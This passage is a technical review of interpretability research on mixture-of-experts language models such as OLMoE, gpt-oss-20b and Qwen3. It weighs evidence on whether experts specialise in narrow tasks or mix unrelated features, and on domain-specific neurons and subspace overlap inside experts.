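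Router vectors also matter for what the experts compute. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues kept the selected experts and their weights fixed but removed the router's direction from the input to each expert, one layer at a time. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the error by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The control directions came from the same experts' input weights, so general sensitivity to input changes alone does not explain the effect.

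## One narrow task or many unrelated features per expert

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what the tokens in an expert's region have in common. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert typically responds to unrelated features, such as injuries and electronic components. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee conclude that an expert typically performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Both studies examined OLMoE, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

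### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both studies start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap with others. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120° apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, projecting the hidden state onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that set negative values to zero then recover the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works well when the features that share dimensions rarely occur together.

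It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_f z_f d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ is its strength on this token, and $b$ is a fixed vector. Only a few of the strengths are nonzero. Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features for OLMoE, with 32 active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used public autoencoders with 131,072 features and 64 or 128 active per token. A language model then describes each feature based on the texts where that feature is strongest.

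If a hidden state is a sum of features, an expert's router score is a sum too:

$$r_i\cdot h\approx r_i\cdot b+\sum_f z_f\,(r_i\cdot d_f).$$

Each feature raises or lowers an expert's router score separately, so an expert can attract tokens about both bruises and diodes if its router vector points partly along the directions for both features. Its region in the space of hidden states may still be connected, even though the subjects in it are unrelated.

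### Sums of features and sparse experts

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, explains why such sums can suit sparse experts even without clusters. Suppose there are 64 features at right angles and each input combines eight of them. If the target function is linear, 64 experts are enough. Each handles one feature, the router selects the eight that are present, and their outputs add up to the right answer. A model that treated each combination as a cluster would need billions of experts. Boix-Adsera proves that the result holds, with a small error, for features that are only nearly at right angles, and extends the proof to some nonlinear functions.

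The structure of the inputs is essential. Boix-Adsera proves that when inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in all directions, a sparse mixture with fewer than half as many active neurons as input dimensions cannot even copy its input accurately, unless the number of expert combinations grows exponentially with the dimension.

Boix-Adsera tested the idea by training small networks to imitate the middle feed-forward layers of three ordinary language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Sparse mixtures sometimes matched ordinary networks with eight times as many active neurons when the inputs were real hidden states, but they had little or no advantage on random inputs with the same mean and covariance.

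This shows that hidden states have structure that suits sparse experts, but not that the structure consists of sums rather than clusters. The comparison was with normally distributed data, and clustered data would probably favour sparse experts too. The mixtures also had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, unlike those in language models. OLMoE has only 64 experts per layer. If they divided the 32,768 features of its autoencoder evenly, each would have 512, so it matters which features share an expert.

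### Two arguments for mixing unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues compare two hypotheses about the features that share an expert. Under domain specialisation, these features form one coherent domain, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do. Under superposed specialisation, they are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect superposed specialisation.

The first is interference. Related features often occur together, so they would interfere with each other in the same expert, while unrelated features can share its neurons with little interference. Training should then group unrelated features in the same expert, which can apply a different function to each kind of input.

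However, features with related meanings don't always occur together. A token can be "Iraq" or "Lebanon" but not both, so features for the two names never interfere. In OLMoE, one expert in layer 7 received at least 90% of the occurrences of each name. The argument also applies only when several experts are active per token. If only one expert runs, it has to handle all the features present, regardless of which features it handles for other tokens.

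In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues described interference between weight changes for different subtasks. This is a reason to give each expert one narrow task, because the interference can arise even if the subtasks never occur in the same input. Related features may also need similar computations, in which case sharing an expert would save parameters. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

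Lasy and colleagues cite *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* in support. One of its toy models has 20 features and three experts with two dimensions each. The router limited interference to features that shared an expert, whereas any two features could interfere in a single network with six dimensions. But the toy features occur independently, so none are more closely related than others, and the experiment can't show whether related or unrelated features end up in the same expert.

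The second argument is that load balancing over small batches spreads each domain over many experts, and the experiments on balancing scope did show this effect. But OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, as Lasy and colleagues note, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if training balanced the load over much smaller portions of each batch. More importantly, spreading a domain over many experts doesn't force unrelated features into the same expert, because experts can still specialise by word.

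### How many topics an expert covers

Lasy and colleagues tested the hypotheses on layer 15 of OLMoE and layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b:

1. For each expert and token, they calculated the gap between the expert's router score and the score it needed for selection.
2. They estimated how much this gap would shrink if each feature were absent. They ranked features by how much more they helped on tokens the expert received than on other tokens.
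3. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the 20 highest-ranked features per expert.
4. A small language model turned the features' written descriptions into vectors, and a standard clustering method sorted these into about 50 groups by meaning.
5. They counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into.

Experts averaged 10.8 groups each in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment to 50 equal groups would give about 16.6. Lasy and colleagues predict one group under domain specialisation and close to 20 under superposed specialisation. They conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but mostly serve separate topics. As further evidence, they cite that most experts are spread nearly evenly over subsets of the Pile.

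The result rules out experts whose features all belong to a single one of the 50 groups, but that is a strict definition of domain specialisation. A medical expert might well have features in separate groups for anatomy, diseases and procedures. Twenty features drawn at random from 14 groups would fall into 10.8 of them on average. If those 14 groups were close in meaning, an expert with those features would have a broad but coherent domain.

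The count also does not reflect how many of the expert's features fall in each group. Suppose nine of an expert's features belong to one group and the other eleven are scattered at random over all 50. The expected count is again 10.8. This expert would have a clear main subject, but the count alone could not distinguish it from an expert with two features on each of ten topics.

Other details could bias the result in either direction. In a model that runs eight experts per token, a feature for code may help several experts, but the method assigns it to only one. The others then fill their 20 with features less important to them, which could make them look more varied than they are. Random assignment also gives a lower count if the groups differ in size. If five groups contained half of all features, chance would give about 13.4, much closer to the observed values. Shuffling the actual features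 among experts would be a better baseline than assuming equal groups.

The descriptions add further uncertainty because they record where a feature is strong, not what an expert does with it. "Closing brackets in LaTeX" and "closing tags in HTML" might fall into different groups even though both need the same kind of operation. The OLMoE test also used the layer with the least accurate autoencoder, which left 21.8% of the variation in hidden states unexplained, compared with 0.7% in layer 3. In both models, the autoencoders take as input the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router uses the hidden state after it, so the features don't include what attention adds.

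### Predicting when an expert runs

In a second test, Lasy and colleagues used the features to explain routing in words. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and others where the feature was active but the router did not. The model then wrote a description of when the expert runs. For one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the endings of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors.

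A second language model used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages matched the expert. There were 15 passages with tokens the expert had received and 85 in which it had not run at all. The scores are F1 values, averaged over experts and layers:

| Basis of the description or prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 | – |
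| Passages with the largest expert outputs, as in *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The 100 tokens the expert received most often | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Token lists did only slightly better than always answering yes, while features did much better. In a small check with human judges, the scoring model agreed with people about as often (86%) as people agreed with each other (81%).

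In this comparison, descriptions that list several contexts predict routing better than the alternatives, but the contexts may still be related, because a coherent subject also has many features. Predictions for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b also improved from 0.28 to 0.79 when the predictor could use 128 active features per token instead of one, but those features may also be related. Even with the better explanations, fewer than half of the passages judged to match an expert in gpt-oss-20b actually did when the 64-feature autoencoders were used.

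### Neurons that respond to one concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and colleagues first studied neurons inside the experts. They compared six MoE models with six ordinary ones on 58 concepts, including nouns, LaTeX superscripts, function definitions and words in capitals. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. The network probably represents a concept cleanly if one neuron is enough to recognise it, whereas a concept that takes dozens of neurons to recognise is spread out, as superposition would predict.

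The MoE models did better, and their advantage was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

Part of this advantage may come from how they made the comparison. For each concept, they reported the best layer of an ordinary model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers to choose from, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Even if experts were no cleaner on average, the best of 6,144 would probably score higher than the best of 36. This also makes the effect of sparser routing harder to judge, since Mixtral has only 256 experts in total and OLMoE has 1,024. OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B,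 so it has more candidates for a clean match.

The samples also differed. Each began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but for MoE models the researchers kept only the tokens the expert had received. If 90% of these were positive, a classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. The paper does not describe any rebalancing afterwards.

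Even clean neurons would not show that an expert has only one task. Each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could respond to exactly one concept while the concepts had nothing in common. To conclude that an expert has one task, Herbst and colleagues also assume, based on earlier studies, that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. Lasy and colleagues dispute that assumption. The two studies' findings about neurons are therefore compatible, and they disagree only about whole experts.

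### Labels for whole experts

To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues ran 2 million tokens of the Pile through each model in passages of 32 tokens. They measured how strongly an expert acts on a token by the length of its weighted output,

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert,$$

and selected the 40 passages in which this value reached its highest peaks. A language model saw 20 of them, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. Another model then tried to tell ten further passages from the same 40 apart from ten passages selected for other experts.

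Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. The labels include chemical suffixes in layer 1 of OLMoE, patent and legal citations in layer 4, and the rules of role-playing games in layer 14. An expert in Qwen3 responded to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform specific operations, which may be restricted to one domain, rather than acting as broad domain specialists or simple token processors.

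Some of the failed labels were too narrow. One limited an expert in Qwen3 to philosophical, legal or logical propositions, although the expert was active in explanations on any topic. An expert in layer 11 of OLMoE received a label about abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages. The other passages included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. These may all involve completing fragments, but a label can miss what passages share when one pattern is frequent.

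The paper also describes a causal check of the labels in OLMoE. For ten random experts in each of three layers, a language model used each expert's label to write 20 test sentences. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert's direct contribution to the target ranked first or among the top eight in its layer.

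Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence. Only eight of the 64 experts run on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so the ranking mainly shows that the router selected the expert. Ranking first is stronger evidence. The expert did not run in 80% of cases in sentences written for other experts, but an expert with an average load would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The check also measures only the direct path from an expert's output to the prediction. Much of a layer 4 expert's effect may pass through later layers, so a causal test would have to remove or change the expert's output and run the rest of the model.

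### What an expert receives and what it makes more likely

Herbst and colleagues also tried to measure specialisation without written labels. They grouped the tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters with similar output vectors. Their input score compares an expert's distribution over these clusters with the layer's average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence corrected for small samples. Their output score does the same for the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. An expert that shared no clusters with any of the other 63 would score about 0.94 before the correction.

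| Expert in OLMoE | Input score, 10 and 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 and 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15: closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012, 0.065 | 0.049, 0.349 |
| Layer 14: rules of role-playing games | 0.028, 0.102 | 0.106, 0.417 |
| Layer 9: fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112, 0.176 | 0.033, 0.130 |

The first two experts receive an ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual selection of words. The role-playing expert, for instance, acts strongly on words such as "and", "of" and "into" when game terms are likely to follow. Counting input tokens would not reveal this specialisation. The third expert, in contrast, receives distinctive name fragments but promotes a wide variety of them.

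In OLMoE, output scores rose sharply in the late layers, especially with 5,000 clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence for narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Scores should rise somewhat with the number of clusters anyway, because dividing the same groups more finely can't lower the uncorrected divergence. An increase does show that experts prefer certain words within the broader groups, but the ten broadest clusters are a poor stand-in for domains. The paper's example at this level consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", and its examples of recognisable subjects, such as economics, appear only with 1,000 clusters or more. A low score with ten clusters therefore doesn't rule out an expert for biology or law.

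### Strong effects and ordinary routing

The clearest reason the two studies disagree is that they describe different tokens. An OLMoE expert with an average load receives about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used, but the language model based its label on only 20 passages. Text about role-playing games cannot account for one token in eight, so unless the expert with that label runs far less often than average, most of the tokens it receives must be unrelated to games. The label can correctly describe the text where the expert has its largest effect without describing what it usually receives.

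Lasy and colleagues tested this labelling method on passages containing any token the expert had received and got an average score of 0.31 for OLMoE. About 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Part of the difference from 0.8 comes from the test itself. A label that matches 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones scores 0.80 with ten of each, but 0.55 with 15 positives and 85 negatives. Lasy and colleagues also required a closer match between the label and the context. The remaining gap still suggests that labels based on the strongest effects do not describe ordinary routing well.

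The instructions to the language models also favoured different conclusions. Herbst and colleagues asked the model for one precise hypothesis about what all the examples had in common. Lasy and colleagues asked it to merge similar patterns but keep distinct ones separate, and their scorer was told that a description might contain many unrelated cases. A summary of 45 features will tend to look more like a collection, and less like a single task, than a short label will.

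Lasy and colleagues rank features by their average effect on expert selection, but they show the language model the passages where each feature is strongest. Their method therefore gives a broader picture of an expert's tokens than the strongest activations alone would, but not a representative sample. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely free of superposition. As Lasy and colleagues point out, even good evidence that an expert takes part in a task, such as processing Spanish, does not show that it does nothing else.

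*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a third study using sparse autoencoders, found more coherence. It assigns 28 of 128 experts to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, and reports that experts in the same domain cover different subfields. For example, one has mostly features for Java and another mostly features for web pages. This need not contradict the cluster counts. An expert with nine features about Java and eleven on scattered topics would look like a Java specialist in a display of its most common words but occupy about 11 of 50 groups.

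Unrelated features in one expert may also matter less to the model than they seem, because a token passes through experts in many layers. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in each of nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat), and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise found sequences of experts that mostly processed names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

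With 32 experts in each layer, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of nine top-ranked experts, so tokens with the same sequence are unsurprisingly similar. A single expert might process tokens about both injuries and diodes, and the next layer can send the two groups to different experts. This would explain how processing can be orderly overall even though individual experts are mixed, but it would also mean that the expert is not the coherent unit the classic view assumes it to be.

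### What a joint test would need

A decisive test would have to use the same experts and the same tokens for both hypotheses. It would sample at random from all the tokens each expert receives, record the magnitude of the expert's output on each one, and group the tokens by feature. This would show whether most of an expert's total effect comes from a few kinds of token or from many unrelated kinds. The same scorer could then evaluate both labelling methods, once with all tokens weighted equally and once with each token weighted by the magnitude of the output.

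The test would also have to compare how the expert changes the hidden states of tokens in each group. Tokens about bruises and diodes might need the same operation, perhaps completing a technical term, even though they look unrelated. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group similar inputs or inputs that require similar processing. An expert has one task, despite its varied inputs, if it makes similar changes in all its groups, and several if the changes differ.

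Finally, researchers would need to disable the expert for one group of tokens at a time and compare the damage with what happens when they disable another active expert instead. Removing an expert with one narrow task should do serious harm in one group and little in the rest, while removing one that serves many unrelated features should do harm in several.

A test that removes only single experts could miss functions that depend on two or more of them. In an experiment on factual recall, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B whose contribution was specific to the facts tested, although it explained only part of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the single expert they selected did not have a fact-specific effect, but the pair of experts that the router normally chose did.

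## Domain-specific neurons inside shared experts

An expert that processes code, medicine and fiction may rely on different neurons for each. Counting the tokens sent to each expert can't detect this, because it treats the expert as a single unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, therefore compares which neurons within the experts each domain uses. Two samples of text from the same domain relied on largely the same neurons, while samples from different domains relied on mostly different ones.

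### Scoring neurons

A neuron here is one of the intermediate units of an expert. For each token, it computes one number from the hidden state, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the expert's output. Each layer of OLMoE has 65,536 neurons. Zhou and colleagues score neuron $i$ of expert $e$ on a collection of text $D$ by

$$I_i^e(D)=\lVert w_i^e\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t\in D}\bigl(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\bigr)^2},$$

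where $w_i^e$ is the neuron's output vector, $a_i^e(t)$ its activation on token $t$, and $p^e(t)$ the expert's routing weight, which is zero when the expert does not run. Take a neuron whose output vector has length 2. On the first token the routing weight is 0.2 and the activation 2, on the second they are 0.1 and 3, and on the third the expert does not run. The score is $2\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=1$.

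The score measures how much a neuron adds to the layer's output, but not whether this helps the prediction. Two neurons whose effects cancel out could both rank highly. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that a score based on gradients of the error is better than scores based on magnitude at finding the neurons a task depends on.

Zhou and colleagues examined OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models. They used nine groups of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free-form text and as multiple-choice questions, plus free-form code. Each group has 128 documents from two or three datasets, split at random into 64 for discovery and 64 for validation. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each sample. Discovery and validation sets from the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while discovery sets from different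 groups shared 15–24%. Randomly selected neurons would overlap by 6.25%. The difference also appeared when they selected 1%, 3.125% or 12.5% of the neurons.

Two samples from one group share a format and the same few datasets as well as a domain. Comparing the free-form and multiple-choice texts of one domain helps to separate these factors. The table shows averages over all six models and four set sizes. The first row is calculated from the published averages.

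| What the two samples have in common | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Neither domain nor format | 13% |
| Free-form format only | 15% |
| Multiple-choice format only | 21% |
| Domain only | 35% |
| Domain, free-form format and datasets | 61% |
| Domain, multiple-choice format and datasets | 67% |

Domain clearly matters by itself, although one of the "domains" is a language. But nearly half of the overlap within a group disappears when the format and most of the datasets change, so the main result overstates how much of that overlap depends on subject matter.

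### How much routing explains

A domain's highest-scoring neurons are concentrated in a few experts. The 10% of experts with the most selected neurons hold 42–74% of them, depending on the model. This concentration alone makes two samples of neurons overlap, even if the neurons within each expert are chosen at random. For example, two random samples of 400 neurons from the same 1,000-neuron expert would share about 160 neurons, or 40%. If each sample instead took 100 neurons from each of the same four experts of that size, the two would share only about 40, or 10%.

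Zhou and colleagues therefore held fixed the number of neurons that each expert contributed to each sample and calculated the overlap expected if those neurons were chosen at random within the expert. This gives 37.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with an actual overlap of 66.1%, and 17.7% for Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 57.8%. The actual overlap was higher than the random overlap in every layer and text group of all six models, so samples from the same group share neurons within experts as well as the experts themselves.

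That agreement need not be specific to a domain, because some neurons may score highly on any text. A second calculation accounts for this by assuming that domains differ only in how much they use each expert, so the neurons within an expert keep the same order in every domain. If an expert contributed 100 neurons to the code set and 60 to the medical set, all 60 would then also be in the code set. The last column gives the overlap expected under this assumption, found by adding up the smaller number for each expert.

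| Model | Same group | Different groups | Different groups, if the order within experts were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 39.9% |

The actual overlap between groups is well below this level in every model, so the ranking of neurons within an expert changes with the text. Routing may contribute to this, because the router determines which tokens the expert receives. If the router sends an expert the commas from code and the verbs from medical text, different neurons will rank highest even if each neuron responds to a comma the same way in both.

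The score also depends directly on routing, since it grows with the number of tokens an expert receives and with their routing weights. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens, the difference between same-group and cross-group overlap fell from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40. A clear difference also remained when they ignored the size of the routing weights. They made these corrections separately, so routing still had some influence on each result.

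### Experts with a preference

To relate neurons to whole experts, Zhou and colleagues calculated each expert's enrichment for each of the nine groups, using only neurons selected for a single group (28–40% of each set). If 40% of these neurons in an expert were selected for medical questions, compared with 10% in the whole layer, the expert's enrichment for medical questions is 4. No expert can have a value above 1 for every group, so heavy use alone does not produce enrichment.

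For a typical group, 13–23% of the experts in a layer were enriched for the group's exclusive neurons by more than chance would explain, and these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. Since there were nine groups, the average expert was enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 groups.

The router also selected these experts more often on validation texts from the matching group. In OLMoE, the experts enriched for a group filled 30.1% of the places on that group's text and 16.6% on other groups' text. They make up 17.5% of all experts, so on other groups' text they are used about as often as the average expert. An expert can thus serve every domain and still be selected more often for text that matches its neurons. The difference was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the figures were 26.5% and 22.9%.

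Part of this match comes from how the score is calculated, because neurons in an expert that receives more tokens score higher. Correcting for the number of tokens lowered the median rank correlation between enrichment and routing preference from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model. The correlation was still positive in all six models, but weak.

### Words that all groups share

Domains use different words, so neurons that respond to particular words could produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recalculating the scores using only tokens that occurred in all 18 samples. This left 6 to 11 distinct tokens, depending on the model, which made up 9–16% of the text. They are probably mostly punctuation and digits, because they had to occur in the Chinese samples too.

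In this test, OLMoE's overlap between different groups rose from 23.68% to 48.24%, so vocabulary explains a good deal of the original separation. But the overlap within groups also rose, from 74.33% to 85.66%. The difference between the two was still 73.9% of its original size in OLMoE, and 82.5–90.6% in the other models.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the same tokens use different neurons in different domains because of their context. This is plausible, but the test doesn't equalise how often each kind of token occurs across domains. If the shared tokens are mostly line breaks in code and mostly commas in medical text, different neurons could rank highest without any effect of context. Giving each kind of token the same total weight in every domain would rule out this explanation.

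Even so, the results undermine the common inference that an expert used equally by different domains has no domain specialisation. An OLMoE expert contributes, on average, 64 of its 1,024 neurons to each group's set. An expert could receive equal numbers of code and medical tokens, yet the two domains could depend on largely different sets of 64 neurons. Counting tokens per expert would miss this division, so the even domain counts in Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b do not rule it out. Such a division would also allow one expert to handle the unrelated features that Lasy and colleagues describe.

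This gives little support to claim 2 of the classic view, because much of the division found here arises within experts, after the router has selected them.

### Removing a group's neurons

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these neurons by setting the top 10% of neurons in every layer to zero, for one group at a time. With the code neurons removed, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. With either set of mathematics neurons removed, they scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 percentage points.

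The models clearly depend on these neurons, but the experiment can't show that the dependence is domain-specific. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the group whose neurons they had removed. Most of those neurons also ranked highly for at least one other group, so a model without its code neurons might have failed at medicine too. It might even have lost the ability to write coherent text, which would also produce a score of zero in programming.

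Performance can also collapse without the loss of the whole set. *Less is MoE* reports that removing 12 of the 1.35 million neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE ruined its GSM8K score but largely spared its factual knowledge. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed about 8,400 neurons from each layer of the same model.

Format had a large effect here too. Qwen3.5 answered 84.4% of questions correctly on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. Removing its neurons for free-form Chinese text lowered this only to 76.8%, but removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37.4%. The multiple-choice neurons were identified partly from other C-Eval questions, so they may reflect the style of the exam as much as the language.

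### Neurons during training

OpenMoE assigned individual tokens to experts early in training and mostly kept those assignments. Zhou and colleagues found that neurons change more than such expert-level patterns suggest. They ranked neurons by score, and experts by the sum of their neurons' scores, then compared the rankings between neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

| Median or mean rank correlation during pre-training | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
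|---|---|---|
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints (mean) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Experts, first and last checkpoints (mean) | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Experts look stable only over short intervals. From the first checkpoint to the last, their ranking changed nearly as much as the neurons' ranking did. Some of the short-term difference between experts and neurons is also expected, because adding up the scores of a thousand or more neurons evens out random changes.

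A more targeted test used 267 cases in which the experts' shares of tokens barely changed between neighbouring checkpoints but the neuron ranking changed noticeably. The same pattern appeared on new texts in 231 of them. This shows that neurons can reorganise while expert loads stay steady, although experts with steady loads could still exchange some of their tokens.

The strength of the division hardly changed even though the neurons responsible for it kept changing. After 20 billion of OLMoE's roughly 5 trillion training tokens, the overlap was already 70.5% within groups and 20.8% between them, and the difference stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points for the rest of training. After pre-training, the neuron rankings changed most in the first round of fine-tuning and hardly at all in later rounds.

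Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, describe OLMoE as settling early, which seems to contradict this. They scored neurons by their effect on the recall of facts and compared the top 1% at successive checkpoints. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.25, which means only about 40% of the neurons stayed in the set from one checkpoint to the next. The early settling was mainly in the importance of whole layers, so the two studies largely agree. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) had already found a similar sequence in older models, where the functions of experts largely stabilised after about 15% of training and those of neurons after about 75%.

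### The same division without experts

Zhou and colleagues did not test dense models, so they can't show that the division depends on having experts. Other studies suggest that it does not. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They estimated how much each neuron affects the answer when a small change to the problem reverses that answer. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

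Han and colleagues also ran the cross-domain test that the MoE study lacks. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 on tasks in other domains. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that suppressing neurons selected for one ability, such as code or mathematics, harmed that ability far more than others. Before suppressing neurons, they can exclude those that also rank highly on reference texts, which would have made the ablation in MoE models more informative.

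Dense networks therefore also use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task, even without a router. The percentages can't be used to judge whether the separation is sharper in MoE models, because the studies used different domains, scores and set sizes. Training an MoE model and a dense model on the same data, then measuring both with the same score and texts, would show whether routing strengthens the separation that feed-forward layers develop without it.

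## What several experts add to the same token

Most MoE models run several experts on every token, so those experts overlap in the first sense regardless of what they have learned. One possible reason to run several is that each could handle a different part of the hidden state, so that together they cover more of it than any one of them could. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* and found little sign of such a division of labour. The experts selected for a token cover many of the same directions, yet the later ones often still improve the prediction.

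### How far the experts' directions overlap

Tian and colleagues describe each expert by a subspace, which contains the main directions in which the hidden states it receives vary. They fit it in three steps:

1. They collect the hidden states of the tokens that the router sends to the expert. A token counts for more if the expert had more routing weight on it.
2. They subtract the average of these hidden states, which leaves only the differences between tokens.
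3. They find the direction in which the tokens differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and continue until they have 128 directions.

The distance between two subspaces depends on the angles between them. The first angle is the smallest one between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among the directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. With $p$ angles $\theta_i$, the distance is

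$$d=\sqrt{\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sin^2\theta_i}.$$

The distance between two subspaces is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles in every direction. The floor and a wall of a room have one line in common and are otherwise perpendicular, so the angles between them are 0° and 90° and their distance is 0.71. The fraction they share is one minus the squared distance, which is one half in this example.

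A distance of 0.8 between two experts is hard to interpret on its own, because groups of similar tokens within one expert also vary in different directions. To measure this variation within an expert, Tian and colleagues pick a token the expert received, find the 256 most similar hidden states among the expert's other tokens, and fit 128 directions to that group alone. The separation index is the average distance between two experts divided by the average distance between an expert's subspace and those of its own small groups. In layer 4 of OLMoE, it is 0.838/0.876, or 0.957.

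The table covers three layers in each of six models. The shared fraction is an approximation calculated from the published distances. The last column is from a later test.

| Model | Separation index | Fraction two experts share | Unexplained part, alternative experts relative to selected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.78–0.86 | 46–53% | 1.08–1.09 |
| OLMoE | 0.94–0.98 | 30–34% | 1.31–1.43 |
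| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 0.95–1.01 | 36–39% | 1.76–1.90 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.86–1.02 | 33–59% | 1.01–1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.02–1.03 | 27–32% | 1.21–1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.05–1.06 | 23–31% | 1.23–1.33 |

Across all 18 layers, the index ranges from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. Two experts therefore differ in direction about as much as one expert differs from small groups of its own tokens. They would differ more if the router gave each expert its own set of directions.

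The index can show such a separation only weakly, however, because no distance can exceed 1 and the distances within experts are already between 0.715 and 0.894. Even experts at right angles would score only 1.12 to 1.40, depending on the layer. The shared fractions are clearer evidence. OLMoE's experts share about a third, whereas two random subspaces of this size in the model's 2,048 dimensions would share about 6%, and experts under a hard partition by direction would share nothing.

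This result doesn't show that the experts' regions overlap. Subtracting the averages removes any difference in position, so two experts could receive groups of hidden states that lie far apart but vary in the same directions, and the distance between their subspaces would be 0. This can happen with a linear router too. In the earlier example with three router vectors in a plane and one active expert, the hidden states in each expert's sector vary in both dimensions of the plane, so all three experts get the same subspace without sharing any tokens. A separation index near 1 therefore counts against the idea that experts divide up the directions, but not against claim 2 of the classic view.

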